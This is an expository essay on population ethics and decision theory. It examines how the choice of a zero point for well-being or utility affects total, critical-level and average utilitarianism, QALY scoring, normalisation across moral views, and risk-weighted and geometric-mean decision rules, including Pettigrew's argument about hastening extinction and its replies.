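Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime well-being. If the same people exist whatever we do, the ranking doesn't depend on where we put zero on the well-being scale. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) states that total utilitarianism then requires only that one person's gains and losses be comparable with another's. If we added 100 to Ann's well-being and 3 to Bob's in every outcome, every sum would rise by 103 and the ranking would stay the same.

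When the number of people can vary, the choice of zero can change which outcome is better. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, ask whether we should prefer a future with 10 billion people living in comfort or one with 20 billion who suffer hunger. Suppose lifetime well-being is 5 for each person in the smaller population and 3 for each person in the larger one. The totals are 50 billion and 60 billion, so the larger population is better. If we set the zero 2 points higher, everyone's well-being score falls by 2. The totals become 30 billion and 20 billion, and the smaller population is better. Setting the zero 1 point higher would make the totals equal.

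To choose between these sums, we need to know the neutral level, which is the level of lifetime well-being at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. Total utilitarians put it where a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Critical-level utilitarians allow it to be higher. They subtract a number c, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding:

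value = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

When the critical level c is 0, this is total utilitarianism. The zero point of the well-being scale is still arbitrary in one sense, since adding 2 to both everyone's well-being and c changes nothing. Only how far each life is above or below c matters.

An empty future adds no terms to this sum, so its value is 0. The lives of people who exist whatever we do add the same amount to every option, so they cancel out. Whether survival is better than extinction therefore depends on the critical level. The table gives the totals in billions.

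| Critical level | 10 billion people at 5 | 20 billion people at 3 | Empty future | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 20 billion people |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 billion people |
| 4 | 10 | −20 | 0 | 10 billion people |
| 6 | −10 | −60 | 0 | Empty future |

The critical level, c, also affects how much risk of extinction is worth taking. Suppose ten billion people will live if humanity survives. A safe policy gives them a well-being of 5, and a risky one gives them 8 but has a 40% chance of preventing all these lives. With c at 0, the safe policy is worth 50 billion and the risky one 48 billion. With c at 2, they are worth 30 billion and 36 billion. The policies tie when c is 0.5. A higher critical level favors the risky policy because it reduces the value of survival, and therefore the loss from extinction.

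### Where to put the critical level

The main reason to use a positive critical level is to avoid what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Under total utilitarianism, a population of a trillion people with a well-being of 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, is better than one of 10 billion people at 5, because its total well-being is 100 billion rather than 50 billion. With a critical level of 1, the larger population is worth −900 billion. A positive critical level also favours long lives over short ones. As Mogensen notes, it makes one life with a well-being of 10 better than two with 5 each. With a critical level of 1, the single life is worth 9 and the two shorter lives are worth 8 in total.

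The drawback of a critical level is that adding a person whose life is good for them, but below that level, makes the world worse. Mogensen finds that this has disturbing consequences for the value of survival. Most wild animals die soon after birth, so even if their lives are good, they are probably below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. The world would then be better with almost no animals in it, and humanity's destruction of wildlife would count in favour of its survival. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined a future economy of emulated human minds, in which copies that exist for minutes or hours do most of the work. A total utilitarian might welcome such a future, but on a critical-level view it could be far worse than extinction.

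One response is to give animals a lower critical level than humans, on the grounds that animals have less sense of their lives as a whole. But if the critical level for ants is 0, a large enough number of ants with lives barely worth living is better than any human population, which is a version of the repugnant conclusion.

Another view keeps the neutral level of total utilitarianism but measures well-being with two numbers, one for higher pleasures and one for lower. It compares the totals of higher pleasures first and uses lower pleasures only to break ties. Ten billion lives at (100, 0) are then better than any number of lives at (0, 1). This view is even more sensitive to where its zero is set. If we added 1 to the higher pleasures in every life, the ten billion lives would have a total of 1.01 trillion, and more than 1.01 trillion of the poorer lives would be better.

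Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, does not need a neutral level in the same way. Adding 5 to everyone's well-being raises every average by 5, however many people there are, so the ranking stays the same. Whether survival is better than extinction depends instead on how future lives compare with the lives that exist whatever we do. Suppose 100 billion past lives had an average of −2. Ten billion future lives at −1 would raise the average to −1.91, so survival would be better than extinction even though every future life was bad. Mogensen thinks a negative average is possible because most creatures that have ever lived were wild animals. Many philosophers regard the implication that adding miserable lives can improve the world as a decisive objection to the average view.

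### Can never existing be worse for someone?

Broome argues that no life is better for the person who lives it than never existing. If he is right, we cannot find the neutral level by asking which lives are. His argument is that if existing were better for Anna than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Anna for it to be worse for. So existing cannot be better for her than never existing, however happy she is. Her life can still be good for her, in the sense that it contains more good than bad.

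Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject one step of this argument. They agree that a world without Anna would not be worse for her. But Anna exists in our world, so we can say that her life is better for her than never existing. Someone who cared only about Anna, like a guardian angel, would have reason to prefer that she exist. This comparison does not require assigning her a level of well-being, not even 0, in a world where she never exists.

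Rusonik and Gilboa connect the question to an older dispute in logic. Bertrand Russell held that a statement about something that does not exist is false, and Peter Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. On both views, "this is worse for Anna" is not true in a world without Anna, which supports Broome's premise. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that premise but block Broome's inference by making the comparison from the world where Anna exists. But on their account, whether existing is better for Anna than never existing depends on which of the two worlds is actual, which is not how comparisons between outcomes usually work.

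If Broome is right, extinction is not worse for the people who would otherwise have been born. Total and critical-level utilitarians can still hold that it makes the world worse, because they compare whole worlds and don't require an outcome to be worse for someone. But they can't define the neutral level by comparing a life with never existing, so they need another way to set it. If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, the neutral level might be the level at which a life is exactly as good for a person as never existing, though an ethicist could accept that comparison and still set the critical level higher. This dispute doesn't affect the zero for QALYs, which is based on comparing a longer and a shorter life of someone who exists in both cases.

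### Deriving the zero from preferences over populations

Rusonik and Gilboa obtain a zero without asking what anyone's non-existence is worth to them. They imagine a planner who ranks possible populations of the far future. Each population is a list of how many people occupy each "position", which describes everything about a person's situation that matters to the planner. The ranking must satisfy three axioms:

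- Weak order: the planner can compare any two populations, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Union: if population I is at least as good as J, it remains so when the planner adds the same population K to both, and the converse also holds.
- Archimedean: if K is better than L, then enough copies of K added to any population make it better than any other population with the same number of copies of L.

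These axioms hold if and only if there is a number u(p) for each position p such that the planner ranks populations by the sum of these numbers over everyone in them. The numbers are unique except for multiplication by a positive constant, so the planner can choose the unit but not the zero point. u(p) is positive if adding one person in position p to a population improves it, and 0 if the planner is indifferent to the addition.

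The proof shows why the freedom to add a constant disappears. The union axiom implies that only the differences between two populations affect which is better. A flat boundary separates the differences that improve a population from those that worsen it, and its slope gives the numbers u(p). Adding nobody makes a population neither better nor worse, so the boundary must pass through zero.

Ratios of these utilities are meaningful, unlike ratios of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If the planner thinks that three people in position q are exactly as good as one in position p, then u(p) is three times u(q). Adding a constant to both utilities would break this equality. The planner can make such comparisons without choosing between real options. For example, a planner may judge that 100 people with an income of $1,000 make a happier society than 101 people with no income, and use that judgement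 to measure the value of income, without being willing to kill anyone to bring about the smaller society.

Rusonik and Gilboa interpret the zero as the position in which, according to the planner, people would be indifferent between existing and not existing. The theorem supports only a weaker reading, that the planner is indifferent to adding a person in that position. A total utilitarian and a planner with a critical level of 2 both satisfy the axioms, and the second planner's u(p) is the person's well-being minus 2. The theorem gives the neutral level implied by a ranking of populations, but it doesn't determine which ranking the planner should have.

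The axioms also exclude some views. Average utilitarianism violates union. It ranks one person at 4 above two people at 3, but if we add two people at 0 to both populations, the averages become 1.33 and 1.5 and the ranking reverses. Rusonik and Gilboa have doubts about the Archimedean axiom. It implies that raising enough people's monthly income from $1,000 to $1,100 can make up for a person being dead instead of alive. They suggest that the axiom is easier to accept if the planner isn't comparing extreme outcomes. A planner who thinks no number of small benefits could make up for extinction would reject the axiom, so the theorem would not give that planner a zero.

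The planner can also let a position describe one year instead of a whole life. Someone who lives for 80 years then counts 80 times, and the theorem gives each year a score with a fixed zero, as in the QALY model. One 80-year life is then as good as two 40-year lives if all three have the same constant standard of living. If a position describes a whole life, the planner can prefer the long life to the two short ones.

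## Combining the scales of several people or several moral views

The published score of a health state is an average over many people, who disagree about how bad the state is. An agent who is unsure which moral view is right can also take an average, weighting each view's utilities by the agent's credence in it, meaning how probable the agent thinks it is. In both cases, the combined value of an outcome x is

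U(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + w₂·u₂(x) + … + wₙ·uₙ(x)

where u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the people or views, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights.

Adding a constant b to u₁ adds w₁·b to the value of every outcome, so it changes no ranking. Multiplying u₁ by a positive number a doesn't change the first person's preferences, but it has the same effect on the average as multiplying that person's weight by a. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers are a million times larger for the same amount of value, so that theory would determine almost every choice.

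Analysts often put everyone's utilities on a common scale by assigning 0 to one outcome and 1 to another, using the same two outcomes for everyone. The 0 alone doesn't affect the ranking, but the two values together fix the unit by making the gap between the outcomes equally large for every person or view. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't justify this step, because it covers only one agent's preferences at a time.

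### Rachel and Ross

Health economists use being dead and full health as the two shared outcomes. Utility theory does not require "dead" as an anchor, as Sampson and colleagues argue, but averaging people's scores requires a common unit. Jakubczyk accepts a score of 0 for being dead on each person's own scale, but uses an example of two hypothetical friends to show the problem with treating the gap between being dead and full health as the same unit for everyone.

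Rachel is indifferent between dying now and living ten years in full health followed by ten in the worst state the questionnaire describes, so her score for that state is −1. Ross is indifferent between five years in full health and ten in the worst state, so his score is 0.5. Measured down from full health, the worst state is twice as bad as death for Rachel, and death is twice as bad as the worst state for Ross. Their disagreement is symmetrical, yet the average score for the worst state is −0.25, which places it below death, as Rachel does, rather than level with it.

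| | Full health | Dead | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ross | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Average after adding 5 to all Rachel's numbers | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Average after halving all Rachel's numbers | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 5 to all of Rachel's numbers leaves every gap in the average unchanged, but halving her numbers produces a tie. Setting the worst state to 0 and full health to 1 for both friends reverses the original result. Death then scores 0.5 for Rachel and −1 for Ross, so its average is −0.25, below the worst state's 0.

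Jakubczyk proposes treating the largest possible health gain as equally large for everyone. This gain is 2 for Rachel, from the worst state to full health, and 1 for Ross, from death to full health. Dividing each person's numbers by their largest gain halves Rachel's and leaves Ross's unchanged, which gives the last row of the table. Dividing the averages by 0.75 then returns full health to 1, with the worst state and death both at 0.

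### What the rescaling does to real scores

Jakubczyk applied this method to a Polish survey from 2016, in which 1,252 people each valued ten health states by time trade-off. About 63% put the worst state below death. The rescaling raised that state's score from −0.41 to −0.25 and cut the share of all states with negative scores from about 3% to under 1%. A second statistical model allowed for people who would have gone below the survey's minimum of −1. In that model, the rescaling raised the worst state's score from −0.45 to −0.11.

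The new scores give more priority to extending life. Curing someone who would otherwise spend ten years in the worst state gains 14.1 QALYs if that state scores −0.41 and 12.5 if it scores −0.25. Giving someone ten more years in full health gains 10 QALYs in either case.

Rescaling makes the most difference when people disagree widely. In another of Jakubczyk's examples, Tracy gives the worst state a score of 0 and Ted gives it −10. The usual average is −5, but the rescaled one is −0.83. *TTO utility rescaling* notes that people like Ted have more influence on the usual average "simply for arithmetic reasons". *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L* reports a real case. Only 23 respondents preferred being dead to the worst state, while 38 did not, yet the worst state's average score was −1.6, far below death. Raising every score below −1 to −1 was enough to bring the average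 to 0.05, just above death.

### Is an equal range fairer?

A defender of the usual method can say that it treats people equally, because a year in full health is worth the same for each. Schneider and van Hout describe this idea in *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities* but argue that the method is unfair. Under Jakubczyk's rescaling, the gap between death and full health counts half as much for Rachel as for Ross. This affects only the weight of each respondent's opinion, since the final scores apply to all patients alike.

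Another objection is that a person's range has no natural lower end, because one can always describe a worse state. Jakubczyk replies that a given survey covers a fixed list of states, and that the rescaled score still falls if someone comes to think even less of the worst state. But adding a state to the list can change the scores of the others. Suppose Rachel scores a new state at −3 and Ross scores it at 0.4. Rachel's range grows from 2 to 4, while Ross's is still 1, so her numbers count for half as much as before. The old worst state then rises from 0 to 0.2, although neither friend has changed their mind about it. Jakubczyk acknowledges that the results depend on which states the questionnaire describes.

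The rescaling also still requires a comparison between people. It assumes that everyone's largest gain is equally large, instead of assuming that the gap between death and full health is equally large for everyone. Jakubczyk defends this with a principle of symmetry: if everyone's ratio between the badness of the worst state and the badness of death were inverted, the ratio in the average should be inverted too. The usual method fails this test, as the example of Rachel and Ross shows. Symmetry is a good reason to reject the usual average, but it doesn't select a single replacement, because the geometric mean of the ratios (multiply the two and take the square root) also passes. That method gives Rachel and Ross a tie as well, but it puts Tracy and Ted's worst state at −2.3 instead of −0.83.

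A rival proposal sets everyone's range by the worst living state, even for people who think death is worse. Jakubczyk shows that this can rate a state as worse than death when everyone rates it as better. Suppose Alice and Bob both give a moderate state a score of 0.1, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Alice gives the worst state 0.05 and Bob gives it −1. The moderate state is then 94.7% as bad as the worst state for Alice and 45% as bad for Bob, or 69.9% on average. The worst state is on average 1.475 times as bad as death, so the moderate state is rated 0.699·1.475, or 1.03, times as bad as death. Jakubczyk's own method can't produce this result, because it multiplies each person's numbers by a positive constant before averaging them.

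### Three moral views and two options

Combining moral views raises the same problem, with extinction in place of death. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine an agent who gives a credence of one third to each of three utilitarian views. Value has no upper or lower limit on the first view, both limits on the second, and only an upper limit on the third. On all three, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1.

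The agent must choose between a cautious option and an upside-focused one. The cautious option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

| View | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future | Cautious option | Upside-focused option |
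|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Upper and lower limits | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The last two columns follow from the others. On the third view, for example, the cautious option is worth 0.05·1 + 0.9·0.8 = 0.77, and the upside-focused option is worth 0.7·1 − 0.1·10,000 = −999.3. Averaging over the three views gives

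cautious: (0.05 + 0.77 + 0.77)/3 = 0.53

upside-focused: (0.6 + 0.6 − 999.3)/3 = −332.7

The cautious option is by far the better one, and the upside-focused option is much worse than certain extinction. In Forethought's survival-and-flourishing model, F is the value of surviving futures. An agent who averages F over several moral views in this way accepts the same unit.

Now suppose the views agree instead about the gap between extinction and the worst future. Extinction stays at 0 and the worst future goes to −1 on every view. The first two views already meet this condition, so only the third changes. We divide all its numbers by 10,000, which makes the cautious option worth 0.00008 and the upside-focused option −0.0999. The averages become

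cautious: (0.05 + 0.77 + 0.00008)/3 = 0.27

upside-focused: (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.0999)/3 = 0.37

The upside-focused option is now better, although no view has changed its ranking of any gamble and extinction is still at 0 on all three. Dividing the third view's original numbers by anything more than about 2,600 would reverse the recommendation. Adding a constant can't reverse it, because both options gain the same amount. If we added 10,000 to all the third view's original numbers, so that its worst future was at 0, both options would gain 3,333 on average and the cautious one would keep its lead.

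The cautious option scores higher on two of the three views under either unit. The upside-focused option wins under the second unit because it leads by 0.55 on the view with no limits and trails by only 0.17 and 0.10 on the other two.

### Range and pairwise comparison

A third method, range normalisation, makes the gap between the worst and best futures the same on every view, as Jakubczyk does for people's health scores. The gap is 2 on each of the first two views and 10,001 on the third, so we divide each view's utilities by its gap.

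Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to compare the views two at a time. The view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit both count each additional bad thing in full, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. The gap between zero and the upper limit is plausibly the same size on the two views that have an upper limit. Together, these comparisons put all three views on one scale. With the numbers in the table, we keep the values for the two limited views and multiply those for the view with no limits by 10,000, so that its worst future is at −10,000, as it is on the view with only an upper limit.

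| Gap on which the views agree | Cautious option | Upside-focused option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future | 0.53 | −332.7 | Cautious |
| Worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside-focused |
| Worst to best future | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside-focused |
| Different gaps for each pair of views | 167 | 1,667 | Upside-focused |

Extinction is at 0 in all four rows, so the differences between the recommendations come entirely from the units.

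Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because they make the weight of a view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the view with no limits, this makes the best feasible future over a billion times better than before. If that future were still assigned a value of 1, saving a given number of lives would count for less than a billionth of what it did before on that view, but for about as much as before on a view with limits. An agent who learned that the universe is large would therefore almost ignore the view on which its size matters most.

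This is a strong objection to using extreme futures as the unit, including the pair of extinction and the best future that Forethought uses elsewhere in the essay. It doesn't affect that pair when the agent accepts a single moral view, because there are no other views to weigh against it. The pairwise method avoids the objection but requires a judgement about what each pair of views has in common, and other judgements are possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one reason to give the view with no limits less weight, which is that it might be better served by having most of its influence in possible worlds where far more value is within reach, and little in ours.

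### Giving each view an equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) start from the idea that views with equal credence should have equal influence on what the agent does. They illustrate how this can fail with two kinds of utilitarianism, which rank worlds by total and by average well-being. If we assume that the two views agree about how much is at stake in a world with one person, then far more is at stake on the total view in a world of billions. An agent would then nearly always follow the total view, even if they found the average view much more probable. If we instead assume that the two agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view dominates.

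Range normalisation does not give views equal influence either. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 1% in a view that absolutely forbids lying, and 99% in a utilitarian view whose outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family of four by lying. If the two ranges are made equal, a lie is as bad on the first view as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the second. Saving her family covers only about 4 parts in 20 billion of that range. She should therefore tell the truth, and this would hold even if her credence in the ban were one in a hundred million.

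Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer variance normalisation, which makes the standard deviation of the values equal on every view. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. A view that puts half of all options at 0 and half at 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a view that puts 98% of options at 0.5, 1% at 0 and 1% at 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.07. Equalising the two makes the second view's range about seven times as large as the first's, so ordinary choices on the second view are no longer negligible. The method does not need shared outcomes at 0 and 1, and adding a constant to every value on a view does not change its standard deviation.

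The main argument for equal variances is geometric. A view that is indifferent between all options has no influence, so one can measure a view's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent view. If a view gives two options 3 and 4, for example, the nearest indifferent view gives both 3.5. With ordinary straight-line distance, views with the same standard deviation are equally far from indifference. But if distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports equal ranges. A second argument is based on how much a view gains, by its own standards, when the agent's credence in it rises slightly. Under certain assumptions about the agent's ignorance, this gain is the same for every view only if all the views have equal variance.

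The standard deviation also depends on how probable each outcome is, so changing the probabilities can change the recommendation. If all four futures in the three-view example are equally probable beforehand, the standard deviations are 0.71, 0.79 and 4,330, and the upside-focused option leads by 0.11 after we divide by them. If the worst future has a probability of only 1% and the others share the rest equally, the third view's standard deviation falls to 995. This gives its worst future more weight, and the cautious option leads by 0.08. Moorhouse and MacAskill, using their own assumptions, also find the two options close, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

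Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would take these probabilities from what the agent believed before seeing any evidence, so that the scales do not change as the agent learns. They also reject setting the scales afresh for each decision, because this can lead to intransitive choices. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.4 in a view that ranks C above B above A, 0.3 in one that ranks A above C above B, and 0.3 in one that ranks B above A above C. When only two options are available, normalisation gives every view the same gap between them, so the option with more credence behind it wins. B then beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Fixed scales avoid this problem, but an agent will often not know where an option lies in the distribution of all the options they might ever face.

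Some philosophers would object that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. If a moral view implies that the stakes are enormous, an agent who scales down its numbers may misrepresent it. The authors disagree among themselves about whether giving views equal say shows how they really compare, but they suggest it can still be a sensible rule for keeping improbable but extreme views from deciding everything.

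### If the scales cannot be compared

Sceptics deny that a correct unit exists. The philosophers James Hudson and Edward Gracely argue that comparisons of value between moral theories are never possible, and Broome argues that they almost never are. Many economists have taken the same view of comparisons between people. List (2002) argues in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* that even the best evidence about two people's preferences does not determine how their utilities compare, though he thinks there is a non-arbitrary way to settle the question.

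If the sceptics are right, the figures of 0.53 and −332.7 do not measure anything. Giving extinction the same number on every view would not create a common scale, because it fixes only the constants, which cancel when options are compared. An agent could still adopt equal variances as a fair compromise between the views, just as voters can agree on a voting rule without comparing how strongly they feel.

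An agent could also avoid common units. It could follow the view with the highest credence, but this rule gives no answer when three views tie. It could instead choose an option if the views that favor it have the most total credence, which in the example is the cautious option, with two thirds. But applying this second rule to two options at a time leads to the same circle of choices between A, B and C.

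Gustafsson raises a more serious problem in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. An agent who follows the most probable view can make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every view the agent has any credence in. Gustafsson argues that other methods that avoid comparing value across views, including variance normalisation, have the same problem. An agent who kept the same scales and credences throughout, and compared whole plans instead of single steps, would avoid it, because if every view ranks one plan below another, so does any average of them with fixed positive weights, whichever units the agent has chosen.

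## Decision rules that depend on where zero is

An agent who averages several moral views still maximises expected utility, so adding the same constant to every utility changes none of its choices. Some other decision rules combine utilities in ways that make the constant matter. We can test a rule by replacing every utility u with a·u + b, where a is positive, and checking whether any choice changes.

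| Rule | What the agent does | Effect of replacing u with a·u + b |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Maximises the probability-weighted average | None |
| Maximin | Picks the option whose worst outcome is best | None |
| Minimax regret | Keeps the largest possible regret as small as it can | None |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | Maximises an average that can give bad outcomes extra weight | None |
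| Geometric mean | Maximises a product of utilities | b can change the choice |
| Nash bargaining | Maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal | None, if the value of "no deal" moves too |
| Prospect theory | Counts losses from a reference point more heavily than gains | None, if the reference point moves too |

An option's regret in a given state of the world is the gap between its utility and that of the best option available in that state. Suppose the walker with the umbrella values being dry with free hands at 8, dry with an umbrella at 4, and wet at 2. Under maximin, she should take the umbrella, because its worst outcome is 4 and the alternative's is 2. Under minimax regret, she should leave it behind, because her maximum regret is then 2 (if it rains), compared with 4 if she takes it (and it doesn't rain). Adding 100 to every utility raises both worst outcomes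 by 100 and does not change the regrets.

Adding a different constant to the utilities in each state doesn't change the choice under minimax regret, or under expected utility in Savage's framework, but it can under maximin. If we add 10 to both utilities for rain, the worst outcome is still 4 with the umbrella but becomes 8 without it, so by maximin she should now leave the umbrella behind.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

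The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule that lets an agent care about how good the worst outcomes are, beyond what their probabilities imply. List an option's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + …

where P₂ is the probability of getting the second outcome or better, P₃ the probability of getting the third or better, and so on. The risk function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(P) is just P, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) is P^k with k above 1, the agent is risk-averse, because each improvement on the worst outcome counts for less than its probability.

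A birdwatcher can see 49 new species for certain at one reserve, or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. Each species adds one unit to her utility. The gamble has an expected utility of 50, but with k = 1.5 its risk-weighted value is only 100·0.5^1.5, or about 35, so she chooses the 49. Adding 10 to the utility of every outcome raises u₁, the utility of the worst outcome, by 10 and leaves the differences between outcomes unchanged. The two options are then worth 59 and about 45, and she makes the same choice.

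The rule gives up the independence axiom, so it can also fit the choices in Allais's example. With k = 1.3 and utility proportional to money, it ranks $2,400 for certain above the first gamble (2,400 against 2,392.5), but ranks the 33% chance of $2,500 above the 34% chance of $2,400 (591.6 against 590.4).

### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, combines this rule with total utilitarianism. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, and 0 stands for non-existence. The future can go in four ways:

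| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other three outcomes in proportion. The donor can instead give to a Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and has the opposite effect on these probabilities. The Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units.

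With k = 1.5, however, it lowers risk-weighted expected utility by about 9 million, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. This is because the happy future's probability of 1 in 100,000 gets a weight of only about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's probability of 1 in 10 million gets a weight of 1.5 in 10 million, nearly five times as much. On these numbers, any donor with k above about 1.41 should prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

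This result doesn't depend on which outcome is assigned 0. If we add 10¹⁹ to every utility, the miserable future is at 0 and extinction is slightly above 10¹⁹, but each option's score also rises by 10¹⁹, so their ranking stays the same. The argument does depend on the miserable future being worse than extinction. Otherwise no outcome would be worse than extinction, and moving probability from extinction to other outcomes would be an improvement under every risk function. With k = 1.5, the miserable future has to be at least 41% as far below extinction as the happy future is above it.

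The argument also depends on the difference in utility between extinction and the most likely future being small. Pettigrew values that future at 10¹¹, equivalent to ten extraordinarily happy years for each of ten billion people. If it were worth seventy such years per person, the Happy Future Fund would be better at k = 1.5. At k = 2, it would need to be worth just over a hundred. Lowering the utility of extinction has the same effect as raising the utility of the likely future, so the threshold e* at k = 1.5 is about −6·10¹¹, which is very close to 0 on a scale that runs to 10¹⁹.

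Pettigrew considers whether humanity might have value beyond people's happiness, and replies that its existence matters because of what people could achieve, which they fail to achieve in the miserable future. But this reply doesn't apply to the likely future, in which many people do achieve it. Giving that future a modest bonus, equal to about sixty extraordinarily happy years for ten billion people, would reverse the recommendation. So the argument is weaker than its robustness to changes in the probabilities suggests.

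### Replies to Pettigrew

One reply accepts the risk aversion but rejects extinction as the remedy. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that a donor who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from the miserable future to the happy or mediocre ones than to extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction quietly, because realistic routes to it, such as a great war, would also make a miserable future more likely. Pettigrew's calculations show that if both charities also improve the odds among surviving futures, the ranking becomes very sensitive to k.

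Others reject the decision rule. Pettigrew had earlier held that only agents who maximise expected utility are rational, and Buchak answered that argument in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015). Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether the following case counts decisively against the rule. Two planets will both become utopias (70%) or both become dystopias (30%). A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and a dead planet 0, and k is 2. The gamble on one planet is worth −2, so its inhabitants prefer extinction. If they die out at once, the other planet's gamble remains, worth −2. If they wait, they have an even chance of being able to end civilisation on the other planet as well as their own. Waiting is worth −15.5, because the added chance of a dead planet reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. Under the rule, they should therefore die out at once and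 give up the chance to prevent a gamble they consider worse than extinction.

Pettigrew also argues that even people who are not risk-averse should support the Quiet End Foundation. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent, and cannot consult the others. Three of them would want to go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend, and concludes that anyone making a choice that could harm others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too.

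Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbing case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. The same duty explains just as well why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it but whose attitude to risk is unknown. They add that our choices affect which attitudes future people will have. A parent might have either a cautious child with an uncertain future or, later, a bold child with a secure one. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favors the other choice, because caution favors waiting and boldness favors taking the gamble.

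Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome before applying the risk weights. Mogensen describes two policies that give two equally risk-averse people the same total welfare in every state of the world, though both prefer the second. A rule applied to totals ranks the policies equally, so it doesn't reflect the risk attitudes it was meant to respect. Respecting them would mean calculating each person's risk-weighted welfare before adding up the results.

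That calculation doesn't work for extinction, because people who would exist only if humanity survives have no level of welfare if it doesn't. An ethicist could assign them a welfare level of 0. Mogensen finds this not credible, since someone who never exists has no level of welfare, just as logic has no temperature. This is a strong objection to Pettigrew's wider conclusion, but it doesn't affect a donor who acts on their own aversion to risk.

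### The geometric mean

Instead of adding up weighted utilities, the geometric mean raises each utility to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G = u₁^p₁ · u₂^p₂ · u₃^p₃ · …

If we rank gambles by the geometric mean of their utilities, the ranking depends on where zero is but not on the unit. An even chance of 1 or 9 has a geometric mean of √9 = 3, so it ranks below a certain 4. If we add 10 to every utility, the gamble scores √(11·19) ≈ 14.46 and ranks above a certain 14. The ranking changes once the added constant exceeds 3.5. Multiplying every utility by 10 multiplies both scores by 10, so the ranking stays the same.

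If extinction is at 0, an option with any chance of it scores 0, no matter how small the chance or how good the alternative. In practice, every option would tie. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation*, a forum post, suggests giving extinction a tiny positive number and letting it shrink toward 0. The agent then ranks options first by their probability of extinction. People use the same lexical ranking to avoid the ties caused by a utility of minus infinity.

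Giving extinction a larger positive number removes the ties but makes the choice depend on that number. Suppose a risky policy has a survival value of 100 and a 10% extinction risk, while a safe one has a survival value of 90 and a 2% risk. The risky policy has the higher geometric mean only if extinction is above 27.5, whereas its expected utility is higher whenever extinction is above −22.5. With extinction at 0, both policies have a geometric mean of 0, but adding 200 to every outcome puts the risky policy ahead, 288.1 to 287.9. As the added constant grows, the geometric mean behaves more like an ordinary average.

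### Kelly's gambler

The best argument for the geometric mean comes from betting. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire while he can still bet on them at even odds. The wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p. If he bets a fraction f of his money each time, his long-run growth per bet is

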